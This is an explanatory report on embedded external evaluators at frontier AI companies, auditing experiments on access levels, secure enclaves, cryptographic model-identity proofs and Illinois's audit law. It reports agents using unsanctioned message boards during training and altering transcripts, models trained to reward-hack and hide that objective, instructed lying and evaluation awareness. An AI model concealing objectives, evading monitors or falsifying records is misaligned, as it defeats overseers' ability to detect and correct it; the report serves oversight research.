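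| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
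| Access | Internal tools and systems, at close to the level of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from past runs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

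The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term in the table. Transluce will work with at least one such model and can read its raw chain of thought, but its public report can cover only models that OpenAI has released. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but they know least about unreleased ones, which are the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company.

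Transluce secured some useful protections. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits of its work in public. A right to report refusals exposes almost none of a company's trade secrets, and it would have helped readers of METR's spring pilot, from which a company could withdraw without anyone knowing.

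METR's assignment at OpenAI may be the most valuable of the four. METR will look for misbehaviour, and for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, in the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for actions that score well. Training records are a sensible place to search because OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreed first phase does not cover other runs. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

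Goodfire's role is harder to describe as oversight, though its research may well make OpenAI's models safer. Its researchers will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff improve safety, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

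Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

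Her point has some force, because an evaluator with a precise question may not need the whole company's message history. But Altman had promised employee-like access without waiting for standards, and Anthropic had begun providing it a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

Anthropic's new terms did not apply to everything METR published about the company that autumn. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers therefore need to check which terms applied to each METR document.

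### What employees can tell an evaluator

A company's staff often know things that its records leave out. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to them. Apollo is one of the two, and OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask it to approve more people.

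Apollo also cannot publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it. If Apollo then found the gap in the logs, it could report the gap, subject to redaction. If it found nothing, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

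There is a reasonable case for attestation, because employees can be mistaken and a statement that the company stands behind is better evidence than an informal remark. The requirement to involve OpenAI before the conversation is harder to defend, because it discourages employees from speaking if they don't want their managers to know they are worried.

OpenAI has dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation does not establish what they did, and any company may enforce its confidentiality rules. Still, the dismissals are likely to make other employees hesitate before telling an evaluator anything that OpenAI has not cleared. California's SB 53 would do little to reassure them, because its whistleblower protection does not clearly cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

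### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The first substantial result of deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work began on 12 August, a month before the pledges, and ended on 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could eventually improve faster than outsiders can assess them, with recursive self-improvement as the extreme case.

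*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, studied Anthropic's measurements of its training, and could ask the company's researchers what the figures meant. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models for this assessment, so it mostly analysed measurements that Anthropic had made.

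#### The missing doubt in the August report

METR could also compare two versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) took this to mean that research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI.

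Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

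Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but it presented a close call as a firm conclusion. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. Testing a released model would not have revealed it, and a better-designed disclosure form would have helped only if it asked for the estimate itself.

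The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's own safety framework uses it in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

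#### METR's estimate for October

For October, METR estimated something slightly different from the August figure. It compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised it.

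Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

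Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the analysis includes unreleased internal models.

METR then considered whether AI had caused the increase. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. It described that figure as subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably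 the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

#### The redactions

Anthropic let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

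One of the most important conclusions in the assessment is that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check how METR dealt with the possibility that a shortage of chips or good data will soon slow research.

This time METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it, whereas in the spring pilot it had left many redactions unmarked. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The hidden evidence might therefore not settle the matter. METR conceded that readers had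 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help every other laboratory, so anyone worried about a race should not want it published. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. Mowshowitz, who accepts that the redactions may have been necessary to get any report, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

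#### What followed

In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

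METR can publish that disagreement, but it cannot decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in Anthropic's framework. The main consequence of the finding so far has been public reaction. According to NPR, the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

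The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Many signatories work for AI evaluation organisations, which benefit if companies follow the advice, but few other people know as much about what an evaluator needs. The letter sets five conditions.

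1. **Independence.** An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make rewards depend on its findings. METR and Transluce do well on this, since neither takes payment from the companies they assess. Goodfire's position is more doubtful, because it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
2. **Several evaluators with different expertise.** Both companies have made a start, and OpenAI's four assessors cover more ground than any one of them could alone. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators share their disagreements, as METR did when it reported that its team was split.
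3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Transluce can go straight to a board committee. Its inability to publish results on internal-only models, however, goes well beyond the redactions that the letter would allow.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The letter asks for safeguards against hostile lawsuits and loss of funding. An easier way to punish an evaluator is not to invite it back, and OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce last only months or weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for a second. The condition also leaves out employees who talk to evaluators.
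5. **Access like that of highly privileged employees.** The letter includes candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this standard. OpenAI's do not.

Anthropic's redactions are hard to judge under the third condition. The letter permits redaction to protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that the pace and methods of its research qualify. A company could therefore follow the letter fairly closely and still withhold most of an evaluator's best evidence. The letter also calls for a time limit on the redaction process, which would at least stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely.

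Some of the people who signed the letter work for organisations that accepted OpenAI's terms. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce announced an agreement that falls short of what the letter called for. They may have judged, as METR did in the spring, that limited access was better than none. The agreement also suggests that an evaluator has little power to insist on minimum conditions when the company can turn to another evaluator.

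### Access and evidence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often tested only the *final checkpoint*, the version of a model about to be released. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Like METR, Apollo also points to the risks from internal use and weak internal safeguards. Late tests are even less reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

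Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument fits well with what happened at OpenAI. Message boards appeared during training in May, and an evaluator reading training transcripts that month might have found them, but only with the right transcripts and a reason to look. Apollo says that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee. Its own pilot does not provide that, which the word "towards" in the pilot's title seems to reflect.

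Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the opposing worry in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An accountant checks structured claims against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on a behavioural test may show only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Evaluators with full access to a company's systems would still face these problems.

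METR's autumn work supports both sides. In September it examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 using some information from Anthropic and an *API*, a connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The later assessment placed the same version in a long series of released and unreleased models, which let METR estimate how fast the company was moving. The assessment's conclusion surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

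The access gave METR better evidence, but most of it stayed inside Anthropic, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis or find its mistakes. METR's methods also produced a range so wide that it could support both sceptical and alarmist views. Working inside a company cannot make up for the lack of agreed measurements, but evaluators who have seen a company's internal data are better placed to develop them.

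### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges published the main attack on Anthropic's plan on 16 September, before METR's team had moved in. Gyges objects to METR's social ties, small staff and lack of authority, and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt by Anthropic to evade oversight. The essay offers no direct evidence of that intention, and Anthropic chose to give METR material that contradicted the tone of its own public report, which counts against that accusation.

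METR's published work also partly answers the charge of excessive friendliness, because it includes findings that an evaluator wanting only to please its host could have left out. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold.

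A critic could reply that METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that catastrophic risk was low. METR may have been right, and in the first review it relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had not presented. But the redactions make this hard for outsiders to judge. When readers must take METR's word for the most important findings, they have more reason to care who its staff live near, work beside and know socially. Those ties would matter less if METR could publish all its evidence, because a hostile expert could then check its reasoning. Other industries usually address this problem with a legal standard of independence, which Illinois's audit requirement and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act take up for AI.

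Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank cannot end their visit, whereas Anthropic can end METR's. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it is harder to call METR operationally independent while it relies on equipment, office space and data from Anthropic.

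## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much their evaluators could see, and neither they nor the evaluators had much evidence about how much access the work required. A few experiments now provide some evidence. Researchers give an auditor a problem whose answer they already know, vary what the auditor may look at, and measure how often the auditor succeeds.

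### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. *Grey-box access* adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each token it wrote, and may let the evaluator train the model further on new data. *White-box access* gives full access to the model, including its *activations* (the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.

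An auditor may also need access to more than the model itself. Charnock and colleagues cover training data and documents but have no category for staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds staff interviews, governance records and information on how a company allocates its computing power.

| Access to | What the auditor may get | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
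| The model, black-box | Replies, and sometimes a version without safety training | Finding faults that appear in use |
| The model, grey-box | Token probabilities, some activations, further training | Drawing out abilities that the model does not show when asked |
| The model, white-box | All activations and gradients, and the ability to alter them | Looking for behaviour that no tested prompt triggers |
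| Training data | Anything from a list of excluded topics to searches of the datasets | Inferring what the model may have learned |
| Documents | System prompts, internal test reports, details of safeguards | Checking the company's claims |
| Staff | Interviews | Learning what nobody wrote down |

Evaluators also need time, because they can't make much use of a model's activations in a few days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, though they thought companies could clearly provide grey-box access.

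### The search for a hidden objective

The claim that black-box access is not enough goes back to a 2024 conference paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Charnock and colleagues repeat two of its reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

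A 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave the claim some support. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to engage in *reward hacking*, which means pursuing high scores from whatever grades it instead of doing what people want. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team failed to identify the objective using only the model's replies through an API.

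This is suggestive, but only one team worked without deep access, and another team might have been luckier or more skilled. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result cannot show which mattered more. If the data mainly explains their success, a company could give auditors most of the benefit without giving them access to the weights.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

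A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it many more models to examine. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training made the model less likely to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

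With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. No white-box tool did as well overall. One of them altered the model's activations to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions, which misled the agent.

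These results suggest that access to a model's internals doesn't always help an auditor, but they don't overturn the 2025 experiment. None of the tools gave the agent training data, which the successful teams had in 2025. The agent also used some white-box tools badly. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue.

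A black-box auditor restricted to the public product would also score closer to 35.5% than 58.0%, because an ordinary chat window does not let a customer feed a model raw text to continue. The raw-text tool worked best on models that had learned their fault from documents describing it, probably because it prompted them to write similar documents. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had then gone through the stronger training against confession. On those, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

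The scoring was also generous. A real auditor who accused a company of ten faults, when only one existed, would have trouble getting anyone to act on that one.

### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues point out that the debate about access neglects two other things an auditor needs, data (the number of queries it can make) and computing power. They varied all three at once. They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that learns to do an audit task from examples with known answers. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters.

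| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to another input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, six hidden layers |
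| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The classifiers make a yes-or-no decision from five numbers. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average decisions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because anyone who can see enough of the model's outputs can calculate the gap from them.

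In the manipulation task, a hypothetical company secretly replaces the auditor's input with a similar one that produces the opposite answer, then reports that answer as genuine. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the probability that the probe would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Probes with access to only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The average with full access was roughly 0.69, including probes with very few queries. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

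How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the company cheated. In the main experiment, the company chose a substitute input that produced roughly the same model confidence as the real one. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this precaution, the auditor could detect the substitution from the raw score alone almost every time.

The third task used real language models. Its transcripts came from an existing dataset in which a model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one transcript, Llama had instructions to deceive, and when asked whether Bishkek was a city, it replied that Bishkek was "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

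Access to just the hidden layer closest to the output improved lie detection by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 training transcripts. For this task, a company could therefore provide most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing one layer.

### When more queries can replace access

A *level curve* connects all the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map connects places of equal height. The scores for two of the language models, using the largest probe, illustrate this.

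| Model | Access | 100 transcripts | 180 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Reply text only | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | Plus token probabilities | 0.691 | 0.753 | 0.883 |
| Mistral | Plus one hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.884 | 0.961 |
| Qwen | Reply text only | 0.697 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Qwen | Plus token probabilities | 0.701 | 0.742 | 0.884 |
| Qwen | Plus one hidden layer | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

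Suppose an auditor of Mistral needs a score of about 0.88. With access to one hidden layer, the auditor can reach it with 180 transcripts. If the company shares token probabilities but not the layer, the auditor can reach the same score with 3,000 transcripts, about 17 times as many. If the company withholds both, 3,000 transcripts yield a score of only 0.798, and the auditor cannot reach the target with any amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried.

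With Qwen, more transcripts don't make up for less access to the model. An auditor with token probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scores 0.884, while one with access to a single hidden layer and 100 transcripts scores 0.983. More varied data might have narrowed the gap. The dataset has only about 450 factual statements for each model, so the largest samples mostly added transcripts about the same statements.

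Getting extra transcripts also takes more than querying the model. The probe learns from examples already labelled as lies or honest replies, and whoever labels them has to know what the model would say when it is not lying.

Charnock and colleagues had concluded that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". They argued that some backdoors would remain very hard to find from outside even if the evaluator had the whole training dataset. The manipulation results support their conclusion, the fairness results do not, and the lie-detection results vary by model. Charnock and colleagues also allowed for some substitution, suggesting that deeper access could partly make up for a short timetable.

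A law that set one level of access for all audits would therefore require too much for some and too little for others. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. That is sensible, but regulators would need experiments on many more tasks before they could set specific levels.

### How far the results carry over

The lie-detection scores fell sharply when the type of lie changed. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On that test, Llama's probes did worse with full access (0.49, slightly below guessing) than with token probabilities (0.57).

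A likely reason is that the probes had learned something narrower than lying. The researchers recorded the hidden layers while rerunning each transcript through the model with the original instructions included. The layers may have carried traces of the instruction to deceive, which would make access look more valuable than it is. An auditor worried about a model that lies without being told to can't count on such traces.

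The fairness and manipulation results come from classifiers so small that the researchers could train well over a thousand of them to use as training examples for the probes. Nobody can do that with frontier models. The language models in these experiments are much larger, but they have open weights and are well behind the best current systems. A different method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve.

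Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting faults through narrow training, as they did, changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a fault that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find. Auditing could be harder still if models recognise that they are being tested. In all these experiments, the researchers could also check their results against the right answer, which a real auditor does not have.

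### Testing a model without seeing it

Companies have reasons to hesitate over giving auditors even modest access. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Evaluators also have a reason to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them.

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer's hardware that runs a program on data that nobody outside it, including the machine's owner, can read. Before either party sends in anything confidential, the hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, and a checking service compares that record with the software the parties agreed to. This step is called *attestation*.

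*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK institute. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using made-up stand-ins for the model and the test questions, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then received the model and the questions, ran the test, returned the results and shut down. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test.

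The trial tested whether the procedure could be carried out more than whether it could protect secrets, because nothing in it was secret. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

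A later trial involved real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. Flash-Lite is a light, inexpensive model, so "frontier-class" in the title is generous, but the trial did test a closed commercial model.

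An enclave can show that the agreed code ran on the files the two sides supplied and that neither side saw the other's files, which removes one of the better excuses for refusing a test. But it cannot by itself show that the company supplied the same model that it sells or uses internally. Anyone relying on the result also has to trust the chip's maker and whoever runs the checking service. Earlier enclaves had security flaws, and Trask and colleagues warn that when a large model is spread over many chips, the timing of communications between them could leak information.

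Enclaves also work poorly for open-ended investigation. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, so the company can refuse a particular test, and an auditor following an unexpected lead would have to ask for permission each time. The teams that found the hidden objective in 2025 could not have specified every step in advance.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Even with enclaves, a version of the problem in the manipulation task remains. A customer who pays for a named model cannot see what is running. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or reusing the answer to an earlier request. If the provider does this only occasionally, the customer cannot tell from the output text. A company could also secretly switch models to give an auditor a better-behaved one than its customers get.

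Several groups of researchers are trying to prevent this with cryptography. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model's weights, and cannot later produce the same code from different weights. It then supplies a proof with each answer. Under the definition in *Sable* (2026), the proof must show that the committed weights, given the prompt and settings, produce exactly the text of that answer. The customer contributes a random number that helps fix the model's random choices, so the provider cannot rerun the prompt until it gets an answer it likes. The proof also covers where the answer ends, because otherwise the provider could cut it short.

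If the auditor and the public check their answers against the same commitment, they can be confident that the answers came from the same weights, without the company having to reveal those weights. *FlashProve-Next* aims to hide even the number of layers while letting anyone check a proof on an ordinary computer.

Some schemes prove less than this. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters, checks a standardised rerun in which the weights are rounded and the model always picks its most likely next token. A commercial service may run the model differently, and the paper says that a proof of the rerun is not evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* is meant to cover the calculations a service actually performs, but its proof shows that the provider has a record of a valid computation, not which machine carried it out.

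That is enough to stop a provider from cutting costs, because producing the record afterwards is at least as expensive as running the model honestly. It would be less useful in an investigation like the one at OpenAI. Proofs might have exposed transcripts that agents had altered, since the altered text would no longer match the model's output, but they would not have revealed that most of the transcripts were missing.

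Speed has been the main practical obstacle. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) say in *TensorCommitments* that earlier cryptographic methods are too slow for large language models and that the alternatives require the auditor to have a powerful graphics chip. Their method adds less than 1% to the time needed to run LLaMA2, a model from 2023. They also report up to 48% better resistance to tailored attacks than the best of the earlier alternatives. That is a useful improvement, but an auditor facing a determined company would want to know how often the attacks still succeed.

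Even a perfect proof would show only which model produced an answer, but not why the model behaved as it did. Proofs also cover only the answers for which someone asks for one, and an internally deployed model has no outside customers to ask for proof.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

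## Illinois's audit requirement and the federal FRONTIER Act

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, no American state required audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first such requirement, SB 315, on 6 July. California and New York already had laws on large AI developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois went significantly further by requiring annual outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require deeper checks of the biggest companies and override the Illinois law.

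### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit duty to the same large developers as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, each developer must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with section 10.

Section 10 contains disclosure duties much like California's, including the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. If a company promised to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons and skipped one, the auditor has to report that, but there is no violation to report if the company never promised the test. The auditor may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but doesn't have to give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate.

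Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks for these would have to compare a company's public statements with its private evidence. METR made this kind of comparison when it found that Anthropic's public report left out doubts about how fast its research was moving. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty is in section 15.

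The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or copies. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or running a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the company could disagree, and the Act names nobody to settle the dispute.

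The auditor's signed report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. It also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with its own redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or security. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the Act still gives them only the redacted version.

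This is a serious weakness, because an official who suspects that a company has used a trade-secret claim to hide a bad finding cannot use the Act to check. The attorney general would have to start an ordinary investigation, and California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests this could be slow.

The engrossed Illinois bill, a version from before enactment, set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general could seek. A company could be liable for skipping the audit or departing from its own framework, but it would not have to accept the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general would still have a signed list of the company's departures from its framework, unless the company redacted them. California's SB 53 has no similar provision.

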